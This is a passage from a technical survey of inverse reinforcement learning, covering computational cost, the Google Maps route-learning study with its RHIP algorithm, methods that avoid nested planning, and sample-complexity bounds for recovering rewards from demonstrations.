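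Arora and Doshi measure the computing time of IRL per update, because the number of updates varies between methods. Solving the MDP takes up most of the time in each update. The merging example had six variables for three cars, each with ten levels, which gives a million states. Suppose there are five actions, and the planner sweeps through every state and action 100 times before its values settle. That takes 500 million calculations, or half a second at a billion calculations per second. A thousand updates then take about eight minutes. Six cars have 12 variables and a trillion states, so one planning run takes almost six days and a thousand updates take 16 years.

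A finer grid also multiplies the states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot with six variables: two for position, two for velocity, and one each for battery level and distance from an obstacle. If each variable has 20 levels and the robot has five actions, a table of action values has 320 million entries, 64 times as many as with ten levels. A camera would add far more variables.

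A better algorithm probably can't avoid this growth in general. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (2021) explains that if the dynamics can take any form, a problem with 12 variables can be as complicated as any other problem with a trillion states. The paper makes an exception for states that split into parts with separate dynamics. This exception doesn't cover the six merging cars, because their drivers react to one another. If the drivers ignored one another, the learner could describe each car's movements with 100 states, or 600 in total.

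### One reward for every destination

On a road map, the states are road segments, so they don't multiply in this way. But as in the Pittsburgh study, each destination defines a slightly different MDP, and the learner has to plan for each one. The world map also has over 600 times as many segments as the Pittsburgh model.

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) trained their models on 110 million routes and held back 10 million for validation. The routes came from two weeks of de-identified trips by people using Google Maps for navigation. The researchers removed trips that had loops or poor GPS data or were unusually long. The average car trip covered 9.7 km and about 100 road segments.

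The number of destinations is also a good reason to learn a reward instead of copying the drivers. If each segment leads to three others, a table of rewards for the whole map has 600 million entries and works for every destination. A table of turn probabilities needs separate entries for each destination, about 10¹⁷ in total. A neural network could store a policy more compactly, but Google would have to run it at every step of every requested route. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) describes how Google uses less computation by calculating the reward of every segment once, storing the results, and answering each request with a fast search for the route with the highest total reward.

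This transfer is easier than the ant's because only the destination changes, while the roads and the effects of each turn stay the same.

### Making each planning run cheaper

Barnes and colleagues first divided the map into regions and trained a separate reward model for each, in parallel. A region can't be smaller than a metropolitan area, because training has to cover all reasonable routes between a trip's start and its destination.

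They then compressed the map of each region. The computer stores the map as a table with one row per segment and enough columns for the segment with the most exits. Most segments have fewer exits, so much of the table is empty. They reduced the number of columns by splitting the few segments with many exits into several with fewer exits. A driver on a segment with only one exit has no choice to make, so they merged each of these segments into the next one, which reduced the number of rows.

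| Compression | Segments | Columns | Training steps per second | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 124,402 | 4.9 | 0.373 | 45.4% |
| Splitting | 125,278 | 3.0 | 0.412 | 45.5% |
| Merging | 84,069 | 4.9 | 0.843 | 45.5% |
| Both | 84,944 | 3.0 | 0.993 | 45.5% |

An exact match means the model's best route is the one the driver took. Together, the two changes made training 2.7 times faster with no loss of accuracy. Merging adds up the features of the merged segments, which is harmless if the reward is a weighted sum of the features but can distort other rewards. If the penalty for a segment were the square of its length, segments of 1 km and 2 km would have a total penalty of 1 + 4 = 5 separately and 9 when merged.

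Better starting values saved more time. On a map with loops, the learner has to repeat the backward pass described in the Pittsburgh section until the Z of each place stops changing. Maximum entropy IRL normally starts with a Z of 1 at the destination and 0 everywhere else, and nonzero values spread by one segment per round. A place 100 segments away therefore has a Z of 0 for the first 99 rounds.

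Barnes and colleagues instead start each place's Z at exp(reward of the best route), which Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, calculates quickly. In the Pittsburgh example, the correct Z for A is 0.41, the usual starting value is 0, and the new one is e⁻² ≈ 0.14. Since Z adds up exp(reward) over all routes, including the best one, the new starting value can never exceed the correct Z. This version, called MaxEnt++, trained 16% faster than maximum entropy IRL and was just as accurate.

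### Weighing alternatives only nearby

Their new algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), assumes that drivers choose in a noisy way for the next H steps and then take the best route. The learner starts with v₀(s), the reward of the best route from s to the destination, and repeats the following calculation for h = 1 to H:

- Q_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + v_{h−1}(s′)
- v_h(s) = log Σ exp(Q_h(s, a)), summed over the available turns

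For the first H steps, the model chooses turns with probability proportional to exp(Q_H(s, a)). After that, it follows the best route, which takes much less computation to find.

In the earlier Pittsburgh example, all three routes are worth −2 and two of them split at junction C. With H = 1, the model computes C's value from its best route alone, so the two choices at A get 50% of the drivers each. With H = 2, it also includes the second route onwards from C, so the road to C gets two thirds of the drivers.

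| Horizon | Older method with the same planner | Share taking the motorway |
|---|---|---|
| H = 0 | Maximum margin planning | All or none (the routes tie) |
| H = 1 | Bayesian IRL (action by action) | 1/2 |
| H = 2 | None | 1/3 |
| H = ∞ | Maximum entropy IRL | 1/3 |

Matching maximum margin planning also requires adding its margin to the reward. On this small map, two steps are enough to remove the label bias completely, because no route has more than two choices. On a trip of 100 segments, the method with H = 10 properly accounts for nearby alternatives but ignores the number of alternatives further ahead.

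To update the reward, the learner compares two continuations from each point on the recorded route. One begins with the driver's actual turn and then follows the model, while the other follows the model throughout. The learner raises the reward of segments that appear more often in the first continuation and lowers the reward of those that appear more often in the second.

With H = 10, RHIP trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL and was more accurate than with any other horizon tested. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way, by weighing all nearby options and approximating the rest. That is plausible, but a small difference in route matching is weak evidence about how drivers think.

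A finite horizon also avoids a numerical problem. Suppose that three different loops lead from a junction back to itself, each with a reward of −2. A driver can go around any number of times before continuing, so the junction's Z is multiplied by

1 + 3e⁻² + (3e⁻²)² + … = 1 + 0.41 + 0.16 + … = 1.68

If each loop has a reward of −1, the ratio becomes 3e⁻¹ = 1.10 and the sum is infinite. The number of routes grows faster than their probabilities shrink, and the model predicts that drivers will circle forever. Barnes and colleagues prove a general version of this condition. In practice, maximum entropy training became unstable when rewards got close to zero, so they had to choose starting values and learning rates carefully. RHIP avoids this problem when H is finite, because it adds up only a limited number of steps.

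### Solvers that failed

The backward pass amounts to finding the dominant eigenvector of a matrix, a standard problem with mature software. Barnes and colleagues tried one standard method, Arnoldi iteration, on an artificial street grid. It failed because Z shrinks exponentially with distance from the destination. At a place 50 segments away, with a reward of −1 per segment, a single route contributes e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²², to Z. An error of 10⁻¹² would be negligible near the destination but is far larger than this value, and the driver's predicted choice at that distance depends on the ratios between values this small. Far from the destination, the software returned some negative values, which have no logarithm. The simpler method of repeated rounds works because it can store log Z.

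The researchers also tried solving the forward pass, which predicts the traffic on each segment, directly as a system of equations. This was faster on grids of up to about 10,000 points but had no advantage on larger ones. Storing only the exits that exist, instead of a partly empty table, made training 50 times slower in their first test city because the hardware processes regular tables much more efficiently.

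Learning to rank the five or so routes that Google Maps already suggests would have been much easier, but this approach was rejected because the route people actually take is often not among them.

### Where the improvement came from

The comparison covered nine metropolitan areas, from Syracuse to Kolkata, and combined each algorithm with four kinds of reward: a weighted sum of road features, a small neural network, a separate weight for every road segment, and a network with segment weights added. The table shows the percentage of car trips matched exactly.

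| Algorithm | Weighted sum | Network | Segment weights | Network and segment weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 42.44 | 42.41 | 48.53 | 46.82 |
| Bayesian IRL | 45.24 | 46.17 | 49.00 | 49.88 |
| Maximum entropy | 45.21 | 45.44 | 49.22 | 50.07 |
| RHIP | 45.52 | 46.26 | 49.26 | 50.30 |

The fastest route matched 40.34% of trips, and Google's baseline, which adds hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, matched 42.74%.

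With the richest reward, replacing maximum entropy IRL with RHIP adds 0.23 percentage points. Replacing the weighted sum with the richest reward under RHIP adds 4.78 points, about 20 times as much. The choice of algorithm matters more if the alternative is maximum margin planning, which is 3.48 points behind RHIP with the same reward.

RHIP's lead over the next-best method has a p-value of 0.051 for cars and 0.122 for two-wheelers such as scooters and mopeds. Barnes and colleagues call both significant, using a looser threshold than the usual 0.05. They argue that their test is conservative because they tested all the methods on the same trips. RHIP's main advantage is speed, which made it practical to train the richest reward on the whole map.

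That reward has 360 million parameters, and training it took 1.4 GPU-years (the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 1.4 years). Worldwide, it raised exact matches for cars from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative improvement of 15.9%. For two-wheelers, exact matches rose from about 45% to 56%, a relative improvement of 24.1%. The two-wheeler result comes from the nine metropolitan areas because the paper had no worldwide data for two-wheelers, although Barnes describes both improvements as global. Barnes also reports improvements in live experiments with users, without giving numbers.

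Exact matches depend only on which route the model ranks first. With segment weights alone, RHIP matched more trips than with the weighted sum, but it gave much lower probabilities to the routes people took. The average negative log-probability, where lower is better, rose from 3.9 to 26.7. Adding the network reduced it to 2.9. A model can therefore recommend routes well even if it describes the variation among drivers very badly.

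### A gate in Nottingham

Most of the gain from the richer reward came from the segment weights, and some of these weights have little to do with preferences. In Nottingham, Google's data marked a road as private property because it had a gate, so Google Maps sent drivers on a long, narrow detour, even though the gate is almost never closed and drivers regularly used the road. The learned weight for that segment was large and positive, which offset the penalty for private property. In Spokane, a segment that the map wrongly marked as drivable received a large negative weight.

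Crusher's learner couldn't represent something its sensors missed, so it distorted the cost of all grass. Giving each road segment its own weight confines the correction to where it is needed. But these weights don't generalise to other roads, and they make the reward harder to interpret, because a segment's weight need not reflect a preference, as with the gate in Nottingham.

The researchers also tested each regional model in other regions, where it did worse than in its own. They take this as evidence that drivers' preferences differ from place to place. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on travel behaviour, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that a learned reward may also reflect congestion, faulty sensors or the options available in a particular city. Any of these could cause the same drop in performance, even if drivers everywhere had the same preferences.

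Tran and colleagues add that a platform influenced the recorded routes, so the routes may not show what people in general prefer. All the trips came from people using navigation, and many probably followed Google's suggestions without comparing alternatives. A learner would treat those suggestions as the drivers' own choices. Drivers following suggestions may also have helped the old system in the comparison, because each driver who took its advice counted as a match.

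Barnes and colleagues called their study the largest published use of IRL in a real-world setting. Two surveys from August 2026 still cite it as an example of large-scale work. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists it alongside a study that applied AIRL to taxi trips. Tran and colleagues classify it as emerging evidence, partly because the data are private. They also call it a preprint, although it appeared in 2024 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference.

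### When there is no cheap planner

Google's shortcuts depend on a known map, predictable turns and a fast algorithm for finding the best route. A walking robot has none of these, so the inner loop has to use reinforcement learning to find good behaviour by trial and error.

*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the difficulty with a tree in which the expert always goes left. During training, the learner's estimated reward may be high at the expert's endpoint and, by mistake, at one other endpoint. With two choices at each of 20 steps, the tree has 2²⁰, or about a million, endpoints. Finding the best policy under this reward may require searching most of them, and the search would only reveal an error in the estimate.

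*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) proves that planning at every update can make standard IRL exponentially slow. In the worst case, the number of interactions needed is proportional to |A|^T, where |A| is the number of actions and T the number of steps, even if the learner's performance only has to come within half the maximum value of the expert's.

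### Sampling routes

One way to reduce the cost is to stop planning before the inner loop has finished. Maximum entropy IRL needs the inner loop to calculate Z. *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) estimates it from a sample of M paths:

Z ≈ (1/M) × Σ exp(R(ζ_j)) / q(ζ_j)

Here R(ζ_j) is the total reward of the sampled path ζ_j, and q(ζ_j) is the probability that the learner's current policy chooses it. Dividing by q corrects for the policy choosing some paths more often than others. The method alternates between improving the reward and improving the policy, so the policy gradually concentrates on the paths that contribute most to the sum.

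The estimate is unreliable if the policy rarely takes a good path. Suppose the policy in the Pittsburgh example takes the motorway only 1% of the time and divides its other trips equally between routes 1 and 2. There is a 37% chance that none of 100 samples uses the motorway. In that case, the estimate of Z is e⁻²/0.495 = 0.27, a third below the correct 0.41, and the error can't be detected from the samples. The method gives up exact planning but still needs practice in the environment or a simulator. GAIL and AIRL, which also improve the policy a little at a time, make a similar trade-off.

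### Learning values directly

*IQ-Learn* (2021) represents both the reward and the policy with a single function, the action value Q(s, a). For a soft-optimal expert, Q determines the policy through the choice rule in the grid-world section. The learner adjusts Q until that policy fits the demonstrations, so it doesn't need to guess a reward and plan for it. It then calculates the reward as r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[v(s′)], where v is the soft value.

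The disadvantage is that Q depends on the dynamics. If someone rewires the two-state world, the value of pressing "switch" in A falls, although the expert still wants the same things. Swamy and colleagues object that the learner must use data to learn the effects of the dynamics and then remove them to find the reward. They also doubt that the method gives consistent rewards when demonstrations come from environments with different dynamics, the kind of data that best reveals a reward. Google Maps would also need separate Q values for every destination.

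Avoiding the nested loop doesn't guarantee that training is fast, either. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, gave nine methods the same number of training steps on simulated tasks. IQ-Learn took 6.9 hours on a small maze, while AIRL took 1.4. IQ-Learn's rewards also had a lower average correlation with the true rewards (0.53 against 0.66).

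### Starting where the expert has been

Swamy and colleagues keep the search for a policy but make it easier by starting the learner in states from the demonstrations. In the tree, they could first place the learner at the expert's last junction, where it only has to choose left or right. Next they place it one junction earlier, with the last choice already settled, and so on back to the start. The learner makes 20 simple choices instead of searching a million endpoints. It may never find the endpoint with the mistaken reward, but it can still match the expert in the end if it does about as well as the expert under each reward it tries.

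The number of interactions now grows as a power of T instead of exponentially, but the guarantee is weaker once the learner has to act from the normal start, because early mistakes can compound. With an average training error of 0.001 and 100 steps, the learner's total reward can fall short of the expert's by up to 0.001 × 100² = 10. For standard IRL with an error of that size, the limit is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1.

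Behavioural cloning has the same weakness in the worst case, but a learner that practises can sometimes allow for its own mistakes. Swamy and colleagues describe a track with three rows. The goal is to stay out of the bottom row, and the expert always stays in the middle. Suppose the learner sometimes slips down a row on the second step. Behavioural cloning copies the expert's first step and goes straight ahead, so a slip then lands it in the bottom row. A learner that tries out the remaining steps finds that moving up first makes the later slip harmless.

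The practical method, FILTER, restarts from the expert's states only some of the time. In tests on five simulated tasks with 25 demonstrations each, it learned good policies on four of them with much less practice than a strong version of GAIL. Restarting half the time worked best for walking, while restarting every time worked best in mazes, where finding the way is the main problem. The experiments measured how well the policies performed but didn't check the rewards.

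The method also needs a simulator that can start in any state, and a real robot can't start in the middle of a stride. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) avoids this requirement by adding the expert's recorded moves to the learner's store of past experience. The learner can then find out that the states the expert visited are valuable without reaching them first. This significantly sped up training on simulated robots, but the approach works only with reinforcement learning algorithms that reuse old experience.

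### Classification and regression

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) removes the search for a policy. It first estimates the expert's action probabilities, which is an ordinary classification problem. Their logarithm, log π(a | s), is a reward that explains the behaviour, and the paper proves that it is good enough for comparing policies under the same dynamics and discount factor. If either changes, the learner has to find the right shaping term, which requires an extra assumption.

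As in the sepsis example, the simplest choice is to assume the reward g(s) of one anchor action in every state. The learner then solves

Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) − g(s) + γE[Q(s′, anchor)]

and calculates the reward as r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, anchor) + g(s). The equation always continues with the anchor action, so the learner never has to work out which action is best. It can solve the equation with a series of regressions, each predicting a number from the recorded states and actions.

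Take the expert in the two-state world that makes the better choice 90% of the time, with γ = 0.9 and η = 1. Its true reward is 0 in A and 2.44 in B, whichever button it presses. Let staying be the anchor action:

| Action | Reward if the anchor is right (0 in A, 2.44 in B) | Reward if the anchor is wrong (0 in both) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 |
| Switch from A to B | 0 | 21.97 |
| Stay in B | 2.44 | 0 |
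| Switch from B to A | 2.44 | −21.97 |

Both columns fit the expert's behaviour perfectly, so the data can't show which anchor is right. With the wrong anchor, the learner misinterprets a preference for being in B as a strong desire to go there.

Other versions of the method fix the average reward in each state, or estimate it from separate data on outcomes. All of them need demonstrations that cover the relevant actions, and all have trouble with experts that rarely make mistakes. If an expert takes an action 0.1% of the time and the learner estimates 1%, the estimate is off by less than one percentage point, but its logarithm is off by 2.3.

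In simulations, the new method estimated rewards more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier method that learned only from the moments when the expert took the anchor action. With 200 demonstrations in which that action was rare, the new method's average squared error was 0.91, against 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 demonstrations and a more common anchor action, the errors were close, at 0.60 and 0.70. However, both methods in this comparison took their estimate of the expert's policy from AIRL, which has its own training loop. A separate experiment used behavioural cloning for that step.

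Chen and colleagues also recover the reward in stages, but for continuous actions such as the force a robot applies. They first train a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into expert-like actions through small corrections. These corrections give the slope of the log-probability, or how fast it changes as the action changes. For a soft-optimal expert, this slope matches the slope of Q up to a known scale, so the learner can fit Q to it.

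The slopes don't determine how Q compares between states, because adding the same number to all the values in a state leaves the slopes unchanged. This is the shaping ambiguity again. Chen and colleagues resolve it by favouring small rewards and setting the value of final states to zero. The learner then calculates the reward from Q, much as in IQ-Learn. It goes through each stage once and needs no further practice in the environment. The table gives training times in hours.

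| Task | AIRL | IQ-Learn | Fastest earlier method | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 1.38 | 6.88 | 1.38 | 0.43 |
| Large maze | 6.88 | 10.88 | 3.05 | 1.80 |
| Robot in a kitchen | 9.55 | 13.72 | 3.33 | 1.87 |
| Pushing a block | 1.57 | 8.55 | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| Robot hand with a pen | 4.83 | 14.88 | 3.79 | 1.71 |

The new method's rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true ones, the highest of the nine methods. But the method favours small rewards, which may suit these tasks better than others, and Chen and colleagues didn't test the rewards under changed dynamics. The method also needs many demonstrations, because it learns the slopes only near actions the expert took. Its results got worse with half the demonstrations, and worse again with a quarter.

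## How many demonstrations are needed: what the sample bounds say

Google had 110 million recorded routes to learn from, but a person teaching a robot may lose patience after ten demonstrations. Knowing in advance how many demonstrations are enough would help.

The number of demonstrations needed depends on what the learner has to get right. Matching the expert's performance takes the least data, and recovering the whole feasible reward set takes far more. If the reward has to work in another environment, even unlimited data from the original one may not be enough. It also matters which data we count, because demonstrations take the expert's time, whereas the learner can often learn how the environment responds by trying actions itself.

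Theorists specify the required accuracy by the error ε they will accept and the probability δ of exceeding it. An upper bound is a number of samples that is enough for some algorithm to meet this requirement on every problem of a given kind. A lower bound is a number of samples below which every algorithm fails on at least one of those problems.

### Matching the expert

Abbeel and Ng proved an upper bound for their feature-matching algorithm. They assume that each of the k features lies between 0 and 1, and that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1. The learner's value is then within ε of the expert's, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

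m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

One of their tests used a grid of 16,384 squares divided into 64 blocks, with one feature per block. The discount factor was 0.99, so no policy could be worth more than 100. For an error of at most 5 with 95% probability, the bound is 51,200 × log(2,560), or about 402,000 demonstrations.

The algorithm reduces each demonstration to k discounted totals, so the number of squares doesn't appear in this calculation. After multiplication by 1 − γ, each total lies between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of m such totals is off by more than τ with probability at most 2exp(−2τ²m). The probability that any of the k averages is off by that much is at most k times this bound. A bigger grid with the same 64 features would therefore need no more demonstrations. A learner that copies the expert square by square needs demonstrations that cover every square,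 and in the test it needed far more of them than IRL did.

The factor k comes from measuring the mismatch as a straight-line distance. If all 64 averages are off by τ, the distance is 8τ, so each average has to be eight times as accurate, which takes 64 times as many demonstrations. The learner could limit the largest single error instead. Since the absolute weights add up to at most 1, the error in value can't exceed the largest error in any feature expectation. The same proof then requires only

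m ≥ 2/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

or about 6,300 demonstrations. Doubling the number of features would raise this figure by 9%, but would more than double the original one. This matches the logarithmic growth for maximum entropy methods.

Both figures are far higher than the algorithm needed. On the grid, it came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. In a driving simulator, it reproduced each of five styles from two minutes of driving, including one that hit as many cars as possible. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the widest possible variation in the totals, whereas an expert who repeats a task usually produces similar totals each time.

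The bound also assumes that the learner can plan with the right dynamics. If the features leave out part of the true reward, the learner incurs an additional loss that more demonstrations don't reduce.

### Why some errors fall as 1/n

Under Abbeel and Ng's bound, the error falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so halving the error takes four times as many. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that two other measures of error fall as 1/n for a form of maximum causal entropy IRL. One is the amount by which the KL divergence between the expert's and the learner's runs exceeds the smallest divergence that any allowed reward could achieve. The other is the squared error in the weights.

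The method chooses the weights θ that minimise

L(θ) = (best soft value under θ) − θ · (expert's feature expectations)

The first term curves upwards like a bowl and depends only on the dynamics, which the learner knows. The demonstrations affect only the second term, where an error in the averages tilts the bowl without changing its curvature. If the curvature is c, a tilt of t moves the lowest point by about t/c. The true loss there is only about t²/(2c) above its minimum, because the bottom of a bowl is nearly flat. The tilt shrinks as 1/√n, so the extra loss shrinks as 1/n. An analysis that ignores the curvature can't rule out an extra loss proportional to the tilt.

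The merging driver shows what this means in practice. With η = 1, the driver brakes 77% of the time because braking is worth 1.2 more than squeezing in. Suppose the learner estimates this difference from n independent choices and then acts soft-optimally itself:

| Choices observed | Typical error in the difference | Typical gap in average reward | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.051 | 0.0050 |
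| 400 | 0.12 | 0.025 | 0.0013 |
| 1,600 | 0.06 | 0.013 | 0.0003 |

Only the values in the last column fall as 1/n. The error in the inferred reward and the gap in average reward still fall as 1/√n. The 1/n rate improves on earlier bounds on the same kind of loss, but it doesn't mean that a quarter as many demonstrations are enough for every purpose.

Squared error in the weights also counts in proportion to the curvature in each direction. For a driver who brakes 99% of the time, the typical error in the difference after 1,600 choices is 0.25 instead of 0.06, but the average KL divergence is the same. The larger error hardly matters for imitating the driver on the same ramp, although it could matter elsewhere.

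The result requires a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, a known temperature, and independent demonstrations. Every change in the weights must also affect behaviour. The Pittsburgh taxi features break this last condition because they count each mile three times, but one can restrict the analysis to the combinations of weights that do affect behaviour. The fast rate begins only once the learner has enough demonstrations to get near the minimum of the loss. The demonstrations don't have to cover every state, and the expert doesn't have to be soft-optimal. If the expert isn't, the learner approaches the closest soft-optimal policy instead of the expert's own.

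When actions have deterministic outcomes and the model of the expert is correct, the average divergence is about d/(2n) for large n, where d is the number of weights and n is the number of demonstrations. Neither the number of states nor the length of a run appears in this expression. A matching lower bound shows that no method can make the squared weight error fall faster, except by constant or logarithmic factors.

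Random outcomes can make the problem harder by adding noise to the feature averages. Two drivers who take the drawbridge shortcut make the same choice, but their feature totals differ if the bridge is up for only one of them. Fitting the probabilities of the drivers' choices directly should remove this noise, but the loss is then no longer bowl-shaped, so a search can get stuck. Nobody knows whether any method can both use the data as efficiently as possible and run in a reasonable time.

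Behavioural cloning also has a guaranteed rate of d/n if a simple formula with d weights describes the expert's policy. IRL therefore needs fewer demonstrations than cloning when the reward is simpler than the policy, and more when the policy is simpler.

Belomestny and colleagues cover rewards that aren't weighted sums, and data from one long recording in which each step depends on the last. They estimate the expert's policy first and then calculate their least-squares reward from it, so errors in the policy carry over to the reward. If the learner doesn't know the dynamics, it approximates them with a limited set of functions, which adds another error. More demonstrations improve the policy estimate but can't correct an approximation that is too coarse.

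### Recovering every feasible reward

The bounds so far concern a single reward or policy. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, instead estimate the feasible reward set, so that the choice among its members can wait. They show that every feasible reward has the form

r(s, a) = −(penalty, if the expert never takes a in s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

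where the penalties can be any numbers that aren't negative and V can be any function of the state. The learner therefore needs two kinds of information: which actions the expert takes, and where each action leads.

If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, one question per state settles the first part. The second part takes many more samples, because the learner has to estimate probabilities. Metelli and colleagues assume that it can try any action in any state, as in a simulator, and prove an upper bound proportional to

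γ²SA/((1 − γ′)²(1 − γ)²ε²)

for rewards of at most 1, ignoring logarithms. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, γ′ is the discount factor in the environment where the reward will be used, and ε is the error in the best action values there. For Ng and Russell's five-by-five grid, with both discount factors at 0.9 and ε = 0.5, this comes to about 3 million trials, against 25 questions to the expert.

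Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set a stricter target. Every feasible reward must have an estimated one within ε of it for every state and action, and the reverse must also hold. For runs of H steps with dynamics that stay the same throughout, they prove that any algorithm needs a number of trials proportional to at least

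(H²SA/ε²) × (S + log(1/δ))

in the worst case, even if it already knows the expert's policy. Trying every action equally often in every state is enough to match this bound, apart from logarithms.

The factor H²/ε² arises because a small difference in the chances of where an action leads can affect the reward at every later step. Suppose that in some state, every action but one is equally likely to lead to a good place or a bad place, where the agent then stays for ten steps. The remaining action, which the expert doesn't take, has a 51% chance of leading to the good place. If each step earns 1 in the good place and −1 in the bad one, that action is worth 0.01 × 2 × 10 = 0.2 more than the others, so a reward that explains the expert's choice must include a penalty of at least 0.2 on it. To find out which action to penalise, the learner has to distinguish 51% from 50% for each one, which takes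 on the order of 10,000 trials per action. With runs twice as long, a difference half as large would matter just as much, and detecting it would take four times as many trials.

The extra factor S arises because the learner's estimates must be accurate for all rewards at once. Suppose an action leads to 100 places with equal probability, and the learner has tried it 10,000 times. For any reward of 1 or −1 per place chosen in advance, the estimate of the average reward is typically off by 0.01. But some reward is 1 wherever the learner has overestimated the probability and −1 wherever it has underestimated it, and for that reward the errors add up to about 0.08. Reducing this to 0.01 takes about 64 times as many trials, and the multiple grows in proportion to the number of places.

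Restricting the rewards can make the set of compatible rewards harder to estimate. Consider two actions that each lead to either state A or state B, where the first reaches A with a 50.5% chance and the second with a 50% chance. If rewards depend only on the state, an expert who prefers the first action must value A at least as much as B. A learner that estimates the 50.5% as 49.5% concludes the opposite. When rewards can also depend on actions, a small adjustment to one action's reward corrects the error. Metelli and colleagues add that this makes the whole restricted set hard to estimate, but doesn't mean that state-only rewards are impossible to learn.

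### Is this harder than ordinary reinforcement learning?

With a known reward and a simulator, reinforcement learning needs a number of trials proportional to SA/((1 − γ)³ε²). When both discount factors are equal, the 2021 bound for IRL has (1 − γ)⁴ in the denominator instead of (1 − γ)³, which makes it ten times larger at γ = 0.9. It was unclear whether the bound is larger because IRL is harder or because the proof is loose.

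Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, studied the question for a learner that has no simulator. In one of their settings, the learner has only recordings of the expert and must estimate both the policy and the dynamics from them. Their algorithm subtracts a penalty from each action's reward, and the penalty is larger for actions with less data. With high probability, the estimated reward then never exceeds the feasible reward it approximates.

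This caution keeps the planner away from places where the estimate would otherwise be too high. Suppose the estimate also undervalues the expert's behaviour by at most ε. The policy that is best under the estimate then has

true value ≥ estimated value ≥ expert's estimated value ≥ expert's true value − ε

The learner therefore only needs accurate estimates where the expert goes, as long as it is pessimistic everywhere else.

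The number of recordings needed is proportional to H³S log N/ε² for small ε, where N is the number of substantially different value functions the learner has to allow for. Apart from log N, this resembles the requirement for ordinary reinforcement learning from recorded data, which is why Zhao and colleagues call IRL "no harder than standard RL" in this setting. But log N can be as large as S, up to logarithms, if the task is to recover the whole feasible set. Their lower bounds, which cover data from other policies and active exploration, suggest that a factor like this is unavoidable. Calling IRL no harder than standard RL is therefore fair only when prior knowledge leaves few candidate rewards.

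### When there are too many states

All these bounds for the feasible set grow with the number of states, so they give no guarantee for a robot with continuous joint angles. Abbeel and Ng removed this dependence by using features. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, prove that features don't remove it for the feasible set, even when both the reward and the dynamics are weighted sums of d known features. The number of questions the learner must ask still grows in proportion to the number of states, even if it can ask the expert about any state and the expert never varies its answer. Roughly, this is because the expert's action in each state is a separate condition on the rewards, so its action in a state the learner hasn't asked about could rule out rewards that fit everywhere else.

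Their alternative is to grade rewards instead of sorting them into feasible and infeasible. In their example, someone values a muffin at 1, a cake at 0.99 and vegetable soup at −1, and always eats the muffin. One candidate reward gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup −1. Another gives the muffin and the cake −1 and the soup 1. Neither is feasible, because neither makes the muffin the best choice, but the first is nearly right. The proposed measure is

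incompatibility of r = (best possible value under r) − (expert's value under r)

which is 0.01 for the first candidate and 2 for the second. Kim and colleagues' limits on each expert's loss use the same quantity. The learner estimates it for any reward that someone proposes and accepts the reward if the result is below a chosen threshold.

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the expert's value depends only on its feature expectations, so Abbeel and Ng's argument applies again. The number of demonstrations needed is proportional to H³d/ε². To estimate the best possible value, the learner also needs a number of exploratory runs proportional to H⁵d²/ε², ignoring logarithms. With H = 10 steps, d = 3 features and ε = 0.5, these expressions come to 12,000 demonstrations and 3.6 million exploratory runs. Neither depends on the number of states, and the learner can do all the exploring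 without the expert.

This target is easier partly because it requires less. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup also has an incompatibility of only 0.01, although the person likes cake and hates soup. Someone who always eats the muffin gives the learner no evidence about the other two. Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also acknowledge that their assumption about the dynamics is too strong for many real problems, and they didn't test the algorithm experimentally.

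### Asking the expert where it matters

Uniform sampling is the best strategy only in the worst case. In many problems, a learner can save effort by concentrating on the states and actions that affect its conclusions. (Unlike the learner that chose among mazes, it stays in one environment.)

Early methods of this kind were Bayesian. They maintained a probability distribution over rewards and queried the expert about situations where that distribution left the answer uncertain, but had no guarantee on the number of queries needed. The 2021 paper by Metelli and colleagues includes TRAVEL, an algorithm that has such a guarantee and samples clearly bad actions less often. In a test with six states and ten actions, uniform sampling did better at first, but TRAVEL reached near-optimal performance with less than half as many samples.

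TRAVEL needs a simulator that can start from any state, a requirement that Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022) removed in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, four paths lead to different objects, and an expert recommends the path to a carrot. The expert may prefer carrots to treasure, or may prefer treasure but know that the path to it is very difficult. More recommendations at the starting point won't show which is true, so the learner has to explore the paths.

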